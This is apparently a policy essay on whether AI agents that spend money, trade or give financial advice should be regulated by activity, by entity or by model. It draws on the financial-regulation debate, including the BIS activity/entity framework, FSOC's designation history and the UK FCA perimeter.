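# Regulating AI agents by what they do rather than who operates them

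## What it means to regulate an activity or an entity

Some laws apply to people because of what they do. Anyone who drives on a public road needs a licence, whether they drive a taxi or the family car. Other laws apply to an organisation because of what it is. A bank, for example, must hold capital against losses across its whole business. Legislators have long mixed the two designs without much trouble, because most firms that do a regulated kind of work were set up to do it.

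AI agents weaken the link between an activity and the kind of organisation that performs it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, such as payments or bookings, with limited human approval of each step. The same agent can compare savings accounts for a licensed bank, a technology company with no financial licence, or a private person. Financial regulation has a long-running dispute over whether legal duties should depend on the function or the organisation behind it, and AI agents raise the question again wherever work needs a licence.

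### Agents that already spend money

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) distinguishes agents from the language models inside them. A language model produces text on request, while an agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. Kolt borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should check back with the user, or whether it may hand some of the work to other agents.

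Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same gap as a division of autonomy. The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the means, which it can change as new information comes in, so a person may know exactly what they asked for and still not foresee what the agent will do. Reed and colleagues argue that this starts to matter for regulation once a system does more than analyse and present information. Until then, a human makes the final decision (at least in theory) and responsibility stays where it was. A system becomes fully autonomous when it both decides and acts without anyone's approval.

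The agents on sale to the public in late 2026 fall at different points between those two poles. OpenAI's Dots, which work inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI first offered Dots on a $100-a-month plan, then on 2 December extended them to its $20 plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples. A Dot notices that the internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, or sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves.

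In the United States, Dots can pay through a digital wallet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has access to the real card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that the wallet launched on the more expensive plan in November and reached US subscribers on the cheaper one in December.

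Meta's rival agent, Muse, has spread faster than Meta expected. On an October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He said shopping was the most common use and the average purchase was more than $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which would give the company a financial interest in what the agent buys.

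Human approval is easiest to remove in brokerage accounts. In May the US broker Robinhood began to let customers connect their own agents to a dedicated trading account. According to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened one by late September, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day. The company then announced its own in-app agents, which trade within a strategy and limits set by the customer. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off. Other brokers and trading platforms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

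### Who stands behind an agent

An agent usually involves several parties, and Robinhood's in-app version shows most of them. OpenAI trains a model, which makes it the developer. Robinhood builds the model into a trading agent and offers it to the public, which makes it the deployer. The customer gives the agent a strategy, starts it and can turn it off. Whoever puts an agent to work and can stop it is its operator, which may be a private person, a business customer or the deployer itself, depending on the product. The affected third party, whom Reed and colleagues call the recipient, is someone who feels the effects of the agent's actions but had no part in producing them, such as another investor on the same market.

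The EU's AI Act uses different terms from this report, which can mislead anyone who goes on to read the law. Reed and colleagues point out that the Act calls the developer the "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party they call the user, which is roughly the operator here. The Act has no separate name for the company in the middle, which adapts a general model to a particular job.

Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along the chain from developer to user. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limitations and common failures of their models but not what people will use them for. Deployers tailor the model to the setting where harm would occur, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses that developers or deployers have found. Asking upstream companies to disclose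 more doesn't help much, because some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, and no one knows about those risks until the agent is in use. Reed and colleagues conclude that the firm using the AI for regulated work should keep the main responsibility, while the law should also reach the companies that supply it. Microsoft, a large supplier of AI services, funded the research, but that conclusion does not obviously serve its interests.

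Robinhood told the trade publication Finance Magnates that customers are "solely responsible" for how the agents they connect are built and for what those agents do, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Yet customers have seldom trained the model their agent uses, and many customers of different brokers rely on the same model. Adoni looked at ten major brokers and platforms that accept outside agents and found that nine allow Claude, Anthropic's model.

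### Who may give investment advice

In the United Kingdom, a friend can recommend a particular fund for your savings without a licence, but a stranger who rents an office and charges a fee for the same recommendation needs one. The legal boundary between these two cases is called the regulatory perimeter. HM Treasury (2026) says it "defines the financial services activities that require firms to be authorised" by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator that supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers. A business must obtain this permission before it starts. Government and Parliament decide where the perimeter runs, and the FCA works within it.

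The boundary rests on section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part II Regulated And Prohibited Activities*, under which "No person may carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom" without being authorised or exempt. A company counts as a person. The FCA's *PERG 2.2 Introduction*, a chapter of its guidance for businesses, breaks the test into several questions: whether the person acts by way of business, whether the work relates to one of the investments or other subjects specified in the legislation, whether it includes a regulated activity, whether it takes place in the United Kingdom, and whether an exclusion or exemption applies. The friend at dinner is not acting by way of business, so the rule doesn't apply to them, however good or bad their recommendation is.

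Someone who carries on a regulated activity without permission commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, though taking all reasonable precautions is a defence. A fully authorised firm may also be unable to enforce an agreement with its own customer if the agreement came about through the activities of someone who lacked permission. A licensed lender therefore has its own reason to care who or what sends it borrowers.

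Legislators can move the perimeter. Buy-now-pay-later credit, for example, was due to come under FCA oversight on 15 July 2026. General-purpose chatbots are outside it for now. In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA warned that people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about their finances are not receiving regulated advice and cannot turn to the financial ombudsman or the compensation scheme, though a model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter. A review for the FCA has since recommended that the regulator consider, within three to six months, whether the perimeter should include general-purpose models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

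Roberts reported that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it sees a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion as much like one who asked the internet or a friend. Roberts added that nobody yet knows who would be legally liable if agent-based trading went wrong.

### Trigger, duty-bearer and content

Arguments about "regulating the activity" or "regulating the company" often conflate three separate matters: the trigger (the fact that brings someone within a rule), who bears the duty, and what the duty controls.

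A rule triggered by an activity can end up regulating how a whole firm is organised, as happens with investment advice. The trigger is advising on investments by way of business, and the duty falls on whoever carries on that business, usually a company. The company must get permission before it begins, and must then meet many further requirements, including rules on how it governs itself and which of its managers answer personally to the regulator.

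Bank regulation also starts from something that a person does, according to the FCA's *The Perimeter Guidance manual*, even though banks are the usual example of institutions that governments regulate for what they are. Taking deposits is a regulated activity if, for instance, the person who takes the money lends it to others. The FCA's *Perimeter report 2018/19* explained that authorised firms also do work that needs no permission, and that the regulator has weaker powers over that work.

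With those matters apart, it is possible to define the main ways of regulating AI agents by their triggers alone.

Activity-based regulation applies to anyone who performs a defined function, whatever kind of organisation they are. Financial regulators summarise this as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". For example, an activity-based rule could require anyone who arranges consumer loans using an AI agent to keep a record of each decision.

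Entity-based regulation applies to an organisation as a whole because of characteristics such as its size, its spending or the licence it holds. For example, a legislature might impose duties on every company that spends more than a set annual sum on AI research. Those duties would apply whether the company's agents arranged loans or planned holidays. A firm that spent less would be exempt, even if its agents did nothing but arrange loans.

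Model-based regulation depends on a property of the AI model, such as the computing power used to train it, so it can take effect before anyone uses the model. A model cannot owe a legal duty, so the law must still assign the duty to a person or company, and the developer is the natural candidate.

None of the three triggers determines what the duty must be. A legislature could write a rule that applies only to banks but controls a single activity, for example by forbidding them to let an agent approve a loan without human review. It could also require anyone whose agents arrange loans to appoint a risk officer for the whole company. People can therefore agree about either the trigger or the duties while disagreeing about the other.

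### One savings agent, three operators

Suppose an agent manages a consumer's spare cash. Every week it compares savings rates, and if it finds a better account, it opens it and moves the money there. If the current account is short when rent is due, the agent takes out a small loan and repays it on payday. No product described above does exactly this, but the one that looks for a cheaper internet contract and the one that trades shares overnight come close.

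Three different parties could run an agent that manages a consumer's savings. A high-street bank could offer it to account holders. An AI company could run it as part of a general-purpose assistant, which a subscriber has asked to manage the savings. Or the consumer could download a model that anyone may copy and run, and set up the agent on a home computer.

If the model and instructions are the same in all three cases, the agent performs the same function and only the people around it differ. The agent moves the same savings between the same accounts. When the consumer is £200 short, it applies to the same lender, and the loan costs the same whoever runs the software. If it borrows at a high rate while money sits untouched in a savings account, the consumer loses the same amount.

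| | Bank | General-purpose AI company | Consumer at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | An outside developer | The company itself, or another developer | A developer that has released the model openly |
| Who built the agent | The bank, or a supplier | The company, for no particular task | The consumer, perhaps with free software |
| Who can stop it | The bank and the customer | The company and the customer | The consumer alone |
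| Who can keep a record of its decisions | The bank | The company | The consumer, if anyone |
| Financial authorisation of the party running it | Yes | Usually none | None |

Every version still involves some authorised firms, because the money has to be held in an account and the loan has to come from a lender. Those firms see the transfer and the loan application, but not necessarily the agent or the reasoning that led it to borrow.

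The two halves of the agent's work also differ in law. In the United Kingdom, entering into a regulated credit agreement as the lender is a regulated activity. According to the FCA's perimeter report, placing consumers' money with banks and building societies, as savings platforms do, is not in itself a regulated activity, though the way a particular platform operates may involve one. The agent can therefore move from lightly regulated work to closely regulated work in one afternoon, on a single instruction.

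The three kinds of trigger apply to different people. A trigger based on a banking licence covers the first version, and one based on a company's size or AI spending probably covers the second, but neither covers the consumer at home. A trigger based on training compute applies to the developer in all three versions or in none, depending on where the legislature sets the threshold, and the developer may never have heard of the savings agent. An activity trigger covers what the agent does in every version. In the third, though, the only person available to bear the duty is the consumer, who is looking after their own money and is not obviously in business.

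## How financial regulators have argued over activities and entities

A money market fund takes savers' cash, lends it out for short periods and lets savers withdraw it whenever they like. It does much the same job for savers as a bank account, but it is legally an investment fund and is subject to different rules from a bank. Economists and regulators have argued for decades over whether the rules should differ.

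### From functions to a slogan

The economist Robert Merton made the best-known case against organising rules by type of institution. In 1995 he proposed analysing finance by its functions, such as making payments, pooling savings and spreading risk, because these change more slowly than the institutions that perform them. A regulator who writes rules only for banks must write new ones each time another kind of company starts doing a bank's work.

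Later writers based advice on Merton's observation. *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017), an essay on the economics blog Money and Banking, criticised the American habit of regulating by legal form, because the financial system is no safer when a risky activity moves from a bank to a company with a different charter. Higher capital requirements for banks, if they depend only on size, may just shift the risk elsewhere.

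Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, explained that danger tends to move because an effective rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage, so business flows to firms just outside it. Narrow banking, an old proposal to restrict deposit-takers to very safe assets, would have this problem. Because safe assets pay little, many savers would move their money in calm years to a less regulated institution that paid more, and in a panic they would all want to come back at once. Goodhart accepted that the same problem affected his own proposal, made with Avinash Persaud, to vary banks' capital requirements with economic conditions.

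Tying rules to activities solves only half of this problem, as a grid drawn up by IMF staff (2014) shows. Its rows are three types of firm and its columns are four activities. A rule for one type of firm covers a single row, so it no longer applies if an activity moves to a different type of firm. A rule for one activity covers a whole column and would still apply after such a move, but firms can also move into a neighbouring activity that the rule doesn't cover. Goodhart's boundary therefore remains, but between activities instead of between firms.

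Even so, the functional view became the standard answer to new competitors in finance, usually stated as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". Agustín Carstens, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, endorsed the principle. eGrow Foundation's *Same Function, Same Risks, Same Regulation* paraphrases him as saying that any provider of the same financial service that creates the same risks should face the same regulation.

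Some people say "function" instead of "activity", and others leave out either the activity or the risk. These differences in wording matter because a regulator has to decide how each word applies.

A shop that lets a customer pay in four instalments can be described as lending money or as waiting to be paid. The slogan about regulating by activity doesn't settle which description to use. A broad definition of lending would cover the shop as well as mortgage banks, while a narrow one would let lenders avoid regulation by changing their paperwork.

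Suppose a bank and a small payments company both transfer £100 for a customer. The customer faces about the same risk that the money won't arrive. But the bank poses a greater risk to everyone else, because thousands of businesses may lose their working cash if it collapses.

Two firms can follow identical rules and leave their customers with very different protection. A requirement to keep £1 million in reserve is a serious safeguard at a firm that holds £5 million for its customers, but almost meaningless at one that holds £5 billion. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether "same regulation" means the same rules or the same level of protection.

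### When a limit on one activity is enough

The BIS economists Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) argued in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* that imprecise language had confused the debate, and proposed sorting rules by what they constrain.

In their scheme, an activity-based rule limits one activity regardless of what else the firm does. Examples are a reliability standard for payment services and a cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities by referring to more than one part of a firm's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes. Bank capital requirements are the main example, because they tie the way a bank funds itself to the riskiness of its loans.

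These labels describe what a rule requires, not what triggers it, so they can conflict with labels based on who must obey. Borio and colleagues class a cap on mortgage lending as activity-based even in countries where it binds only banks. They add that applying the cap only to banks creates opportunities for arbitrage.

Some rules combine activity-based and entity-based elements. In many countries, banks must build up extra capital when lending across the economy grows too fast. The size of this buffer depends on an activity, but Borio and colleagues count the rule as entity-based because the amount each bank must hold depends on its whole balance sheet.

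A regulator choosing between the two kinds of rule starts with a service the economy needs, such as payments or credit, and asks how it might fail. According to *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, a rule on the activity is justified when the activity can fail even though the firms that perform it do not. For example, a software fault could stop card payments for a day even if every bank and shop involved is solvent. The remedy in that case is a standard for the payment software.

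A second condition is that the regulator must be able to limit the activity effectively without considering the rest of the firm. A reliability standard for payment software easily meets this condition because the software has to work whether or not its owner also sells insurance.

Much of finance fails the test because the danger comes from combining activities. Neither a ten-year loan nor a deposit that the saver can withdraw tomorrow is especially dangerous by itself, but a bank that uses such deposits to fund such loans is in trouble if its savers all ask for their money in the same week. Similarly, the risk of borrowing heavily to invest is visible only to someone who looks at both the debt and the investment. Borio and colleagues conclude that rules on whole firms belong at the centre of financial stability policy, even though the ultimate purpose is to keep particular activities going.

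Limits on separate activities can fail even when a firm meets all of them. In an invented example, a firm has £10 million of capital, which is the amount it can lose before it cannot pay its debts. It insures bonds against default and also lends out securities. The regulator of each activity allows a worst-case loss of up to £8 million, so the firm could stay within both limits and still lose £16 million, which is more than its capital.

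| Illustration | Worst-case loss | Most it may or can lose | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond insurance | £7 million | £8 million (activity limit) | Yes |
| Securities lending | £6 million | £8 million (activity limit) | Yes |
| Whole firm | £13 million | £10 million (its capital) | No |

The firm passes both tests but would be £3 million short if both businesses had their worst year together. How much that matters depends on how often the bad years coincide. Suppose each business has its worst year once in twenty years on average. If the two are unrelated, their worst years coincide about once in 400 years, which a regulator might reasonably accept. If a fall in house prices would cause both, they coincide about once in twenty years.

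If the regulators cut each activity limit to £4 million, this firm would survive. But a firm with the same capital and only one of the businesses would be limited to less than half of what it could safely bear, and a firm with £6 million of capital and both businesses could still fail. To set the right limit, the regulator has to know how much capital a firm has and what else it does, so it ends up writing a rule about the firm.

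Something like this happened to the American insurer AIG in 2008. It had sold derivatives that insured mortgage-linked bonds. It had also lent out securities and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage-linked bonds. When the housing market fell, both businesses needed cash at the same time. In *Complementary Macroprudential Regulation of Nonbank Entities and Activities*, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz use AIG to argue that rules on separate activities would miss this kind of interaction.

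### Why equal treatment may not be the aim

People who quote the slogan usually want firms that offer the same service, such as a bank and a technology company, to compete under the same rules. Borio and colleagues think they misunderstand what financial stability rules are for.

Microprudential rules deal with each firm or activity by itself, while macroprudential rules deal with the damage a firm or activity could do to the whole system. Either kind of rule can apply to activities or to entities, so there are four possible combinations.

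| | Looks at each firm or activity by itself | Takes account of importance to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Limits one activity | The same reliability standard for every payment provider | A stricter standard for providers with a large share of payments |
| Limits the whole firm | Minimum capital for every bank | Extra capital for the largest international banks |

Both rules in the right-hand column are deliberately tougher on big firms. A company that handles half of a country's payments can do far more harm than one that handles a thousandth of them, even if both run identical software. The principle "same activity, same regulation" is therefore wrong in one of the cases where an activity rule is most useful. Borio and colleagues suggest that regulators should at least specify which kind of rule they mean, as in "same risk, same AB (or EB) regulation", where AB means activity-based and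 EB means entity-based.

Official labels for rules can also be misleading. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, has described its policy on investment funds as activity-based. Yet the main requirements set how much a fund may borrow and how much cash it must be able to raise quickly, and both apply to the fund's whole balance sheet. Borio and colleagues count them as entity-based rules. They also point out that such rules can worsen a market fall in a crisis, when every fund protects itself by hoarding cash or selling assets.

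Activity rules can backfire in the same way. Traders in derivatives must put up collateral, called margin, in case they can't pay. Margin requirements generally rise when markets become volatile, and in March 2020 traders strained the whole market as each tried to preserve its own cash. Switching from entity rules to activity rules would not have helped, because the problem was that the requirement was set without considering what everyone else would be doing.

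The framework rests on reasoning about how failures spread, not on a comparison of countries that chose different rules, and it deals only with financial stability. Both limits matter for anyone who wants to use it elsewhere. Within its own field, though, it seems hard to dispute the central point that no test confined to one activity can detect a loss that arises only when two activities go wrong together.

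### Large technology companies

The slogan became hardest to defend when companies such as Amazon, Google and Alibaba moved into finance. Fernando Restoy, then head of the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, questioned it in *Fintech regulation* (2021). He saw little room to further align the requirements for different kinds of firms in particular markets without damaging more important goals, and thought there was a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules.

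The payments example above helps explain why. If a bank and a payments start-up must follow identical rules, the regulator can apply the bank's rules to both, which may put the start-up out of business without making anyone much safer, or apply the start-up's rules to both, which weakens the protections around deposits. Banks face heavier requirements partly because of what else they do, so the different treatment has a purpose outside the payments market even though it looks unfair within it.

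For large technology companies, Restoy wanted entity-based requirements in areas including competition policy and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep services running when something breaks). A company might, for example, run an online marketplace, process payments for the shops on it and lend to them. It can use the shops' sales records to decide who gets a loan, and a shop that falls behind on repayments may fear losing its place on the marketplace. The company might comply with every rule for payments and every rule for lending, and still have power over the shops because it runs all three businesses.

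Later that year Carstens, whose support had given the slogan some of its authority, co-wrote a BIS paper on the same companies with Restoy, Claessens and Hyun Song Shin. They wanted entity rules alongside activity rules, as interest.co.nz reported in *Bank for International Settlements suggests entity-based rules alongside activities-based requirements* (2021). Their main concerns were market dominance and control over data.

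Borio and colleagues reached a similar position by considering financial stability. They would begin with activity rules, so that a technology company that processes payments meets the same standards as any other provider, and would tighten those rules for a company that dominates the market. But such a company offers so many connected services that its failure could disrupt several markets at once, so they also want rules on the company itself, like those for the largest banks.

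Bank-style rules are awkward to apply to a company that mostly sells advertising or groceries. Borio and colleagues suggest that such a company may need to put its financial business into separate subsidiaries under a holding company, so that regulators can apply financial rules only to those subsidiaries. Regulators would also have to make sure that trouble at the parent didn't bring down the subsidiaries. They would probably need to limit how the company shares data among its services too, since data from search or shopping could help it take over a financial market quickly.

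Borio and colleagues acknowledge that this last step has a drawback. The business depends on the connections between its services, so strictly separating them might protect the financial system but also remove much of a technology company's reason to offer finance.

Andrew Metrick and Daniel Tarullo developed a reply for the activity side in 2021, which they called congruent regulation. It aims to apply comparable rules to comparable financial risks, whatever the legal form of the company that creates them. eGrow Foundation's essay treats congruence as equivalent to the slogan, but "congruent" is a better word than "same" because the rules can differ in their details as long as they limit the same risk about as strictly.

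Supporters of the functional approach also concede a role for entities, since regulators need someone to inspect and fine. An article on Money and Banking says it is clear that regulators should focus on financial activities, functions and services, but adds that enforcement "will almost surely proceed through the firms, entities or institutions" that provide them.

Congruence addresses the complaint that activity rules force unlike companies into one rulebook, but not Restoy's complaint about combinations. If a risk exists only because one company runs a marketplace, a payment service and a loan book together, a specialist lender has no comparable risk for the rule to match.

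### The American test case

The United States has tried both approaches through one body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) after the 2008 crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the federal financial regulators have most of the other votes.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has one tool for entities and one for activities. It can designate a nonbank financial company as important to the whole financial system, which puts the company under Federal Reserve supervision. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, so the secretary has an effective veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). FSOC can also recommend that existing regulators tighten the rules on a particular activity, but they are free to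 ignore the recommendation.

The Act lists the "mix of the activities" of a company among the grounds for designating it, so Congress had recognised the problem of combinations twelve years before Borio and colleagues published their framework.

FSOC began with the entity tool, designating the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential, and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. By 2018 all four had lost the designation. GE Capital got its designation removed by selling most of its business, which supporters of designation regard as a success. In testimony to the Senate, Kress (2019) called the heavier burden on designated firms "a feature, not a bug", because it gives companies a reason to avoid becoming dangerously important.

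MetLife went to court instead. FSOC had designated it in December 2014, and a federal district court struck down the decision in 2016. The court held that FSOC should have assessed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress and considered what designation would cost the company. FSOC gave up the case in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, so no appeal court ruled on whether the judge was right. The court did not find that regulating whole firms was a mistake, but its decision made designation slower and easier to challenge. MetLife remains the last company that FSOC designated.

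In 2017 the Treasury changed its approach and recommended that regulators concentrate on risky activities rather than on individual firms, an idea that insurers had long favoured, according to *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The idea suited insurers because three of the four designated companies were insurers, and experts don't usually see ordinary life or property insurance as an activity that threatens the financial system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* explains. Yet AIG, an insurer, was at the centre of the financial crisis. A regulator who looks only at insurance as an activity may miss the risk that AIG posed as a company.

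In December 2019 FSOC adopted guidance that put activities first. FSOC would look for risks across the whole system, ask existing regulators to deal with them, and consider designating a company only if that failed, which it expected to be rare. Heath Tarbert, who chaired the regulator of US derivatives markets, argued for the change in *Statement of CFTC Chairman Heath P. Tarbert on the New Activities-Based Approach*. He said that products move to wherever regulation is lightest (Goodhart's boundary problem), so a regulator that concentrates on particular firms ends up playing "whack-a-mole".

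Kress had already argued the opposite to the Senate. He said regulators cannot realistically identify every dangerous activity in advance, especially when companies have strong incentives to restructure or rename what they do. He thought regulators were much more likely to be right about which companies could threaten the system if they got into trouble. Kress and Tarbert each objected that the other's approach depends on a list drawn up beforehand, which companies can read and try to avoid, and the IMF's grid allows for both of them to be right.

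In November 2023, under the Biden administration, FSOC stopped prioritizing activities so that it could respond to threats from any source. In March 2026, under the second Trump administration, it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the main differences.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
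| Try activity rules before designating a firm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs and benefits before designating | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess how likely the firm is to get into distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat to stability | Severe damage to the wider economy | Substantial impairment of the system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

The proposal also has features that the 2019 guidance lacked. FSOC could write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to reply in writing, by a set date, with what it intends to do. FSOC would tell a company under review what steps might remove the concern. It would treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to stability in their own right. It would not have to show that a company is likely to fail before designating it, but it would have to weigh that likelihood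 when assessing the benefits of designation.

Some of the proposal's supporters would go further. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, told FSOC in December 2025 that non-bank designation was "misguided from the start" and that an activist council could use it against companies it disliked (*SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance*, 2025). Americans for Financial Reform warned in *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) that the change would weaken FSOC's power to protect the financial system from large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms.

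On 15 July 2026, FSOC discussed the public comments and said it would keep working toward a final version of the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Treasury's account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers household finances, fraud and bank supervision but not the guidance. The 2023 version therefore still appears to be in force, although the council has voted to propose replacing it.

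The changes to FSOC's guidance have had little visible effect on how often it uses its formal powers. Its committee on designations was supposed to meet every quarter, but federal inspectors general found in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that it did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024. For the last eight months of that period, the guidance no longer put activities first. The inspectors accepted FSOC's explanation that the committee had not met because no company had been selected for designation, and noted that FSOC's other committees had kept watching for risks.

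FSOC has used its activity tool just as rarely. By late 2025 it had formally recommended activity rules only once, in 2012, when it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to reform money market funds. The commission adopted reforms in 2014. The guidance that put activities first came five years later, and FSOC made no formal recommendation of this kind while that guidance was in force.

The American experience is a poor test of activity rules against entity rules, because it consists of four designations, all later undone, and one recommendation about an activity. It is better evidence of how the two tools fare in politics. A designation names a company, which can hire lawyers, win in court or wait for a new Treasury secretary. A recommendation about an activity provokes less opposition, but FSOC has to persuade another agency to act on it.

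### What remains in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate now defends using only one kind of rule. Borio and colleagues recommend using both where each can make up for the other's weaknesses, and even FSOC's activities-first proposal keeps designation as a fallback. Supporters of activity rules have not explained how limits on separate activities could have dealt with a firm like AIG, and supporters of entity rules have no remedy for business that moves to firms just below the threshold.

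The remaining dispute is mostly about what regulators can know. Starting with activities makes sense if regulators can spot a dangerous one early and define it well, but watching companies is safer if they can redesign their products faster than regulators can describe them. Kress and Tarbert each relied on a plausible account of how firms behave, and FSOC has used its powers too rarely to show which is more accurate.

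An argument about financial stability also does not settle how to protect individual customers. Someone who receives bad investment advice loses money even if the adviser is solvent and the business is tiny. Borio and colleagues' reasoning seems to support a rule on the activity in this case, because the harm comes from the advice and a regulator can set standards for advice without examining the rest of the firm. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, bad advice from an agent calls for a rule on giving advice, while a company whose agents move a large share of a country's money may need rules of its own.

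## The case for regulating agents by what they do

Suppose two savers each lose £5,000 by moving a pension into an unsuitable fund. One followed a recommendation from her bank's AI agent. The other got the same recommendation from a general-purpose assistant that runs on the same model. The bank's customer can complain to the financial ombudsman, but the other saver can't, because the assistant's answer did not count as regulated advice. People who want to regulate agents by what they do think this difference makes no sense, since both savers got the same bad advice and lost the same amount.

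### Why the function should decide

The CFA Institute, a professional association whose members include investment analysts and advisers, stated the principle plainly in its *Response to the FCA's Review into the long-term impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In this letter, sent in February to the Mills Review, the FCA's inquiry into AI and consumer finance, it argued that "the regulatory perimeter should follow function, not technological form". Regulators would then treat an AI system according to what it does for consumers in practice.

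The CFA Institute's main worry is what it calls "advice by architecture". An app could give each fund a personal suitability score, put the highest-scoring fund at the top of the screen and fill in the order form, all without telling anyone to buy. The company can describe this as information, yet the saver ends up making roughly the choice a paid adviser would have led them to. The CFA Institute wants the FCA to judge such a design by its effect on the saver's decision, even if no single message meets the legal definition of a recommendation.

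Many of the association's members would gain if chatbots had to meet the same standards as human advisers. Supporters of activity rules don't object to this, because fair competition is part of their case. Suppose a licensed adviser spends £60 per customer on checking suitability, keeping records and dealing with complaints. An AI company that skips all this can undercut the adviser by £60 without being any better at choosing funds, and customers will gradually move to the service that protects them less. Borio and colleagues' objection to equal treatment was about financial stability, so it has little force here.

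Activity rules also use what regulators already know. A medical regulator, for example, knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, whether it comes from a doctor, a checklist or an agent. In a 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology, and to leave most of the work to existing regulators. It noted that a chatbot that sorts customer-service requests for a clothing retailer needs different treatment from a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI that takes no side between policies, compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone uses it for.

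That knowledge is less useful where the old rules assume a human customer. The legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, has pointed out that EU consumer law relies on giving buyers information about a product, which does little good if an agent buys the product and nobody reads the information. Supporters of activity rules can accept this, because the rules would still apply to anyone selling to consumers, and lawmakers would change what the seller has to do.

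A rule triggered by what an agent does needs no minimum company size, so it covers a two-person start-up on its first day. California and Colorado both have rules on automated decisions due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California's rules apply only to a business that has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers nonprofits. Colorado's approach is preferable because a wrongful refusal harms a loan applicant just as much when the lender is small.

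The last argument extends Merton's point about institutions to technologies, which also change faster than the functions they perform. Britain's ban on carrying on regulated activities without permission dates from 2000 and was written without language models in mind, but it applies to a firm that gives advice through one. Maarten Herbosch, another of the scholars in The Regulatory Review, makes a similar point about tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm. He objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and thinks existing law needs only targeted changes.

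All five arguments deal more with whom the rule should cover than with whether those firms could comply. The CFA Institute cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because another company supplied it. An activity rule would make these firms responsible for the work of systems they only partly understand. The CFA Institute proposes that the FCA specify what evidence a senior manager needs when the model comes from outside, and require one identifiable point of responsibility for the customer's outcome. This would make it clearer who is responsible, but the manager would still have only the information the supplier chooses to share.

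### Two meanings of "what an agent does"

So far, "what an agent does" has meant a legal function, such as advising, lending or prescribing. It can also mean the sequence of actions recorded in the agent's log, such as reading a balance, opening a web page, comparing two numbers and submitting a form.

An agent that submits a form may be applying for a loan or ordering a pizza, and only someone who knows the context can tell which, but anyone can count the forms it has submitted without knowing any law.

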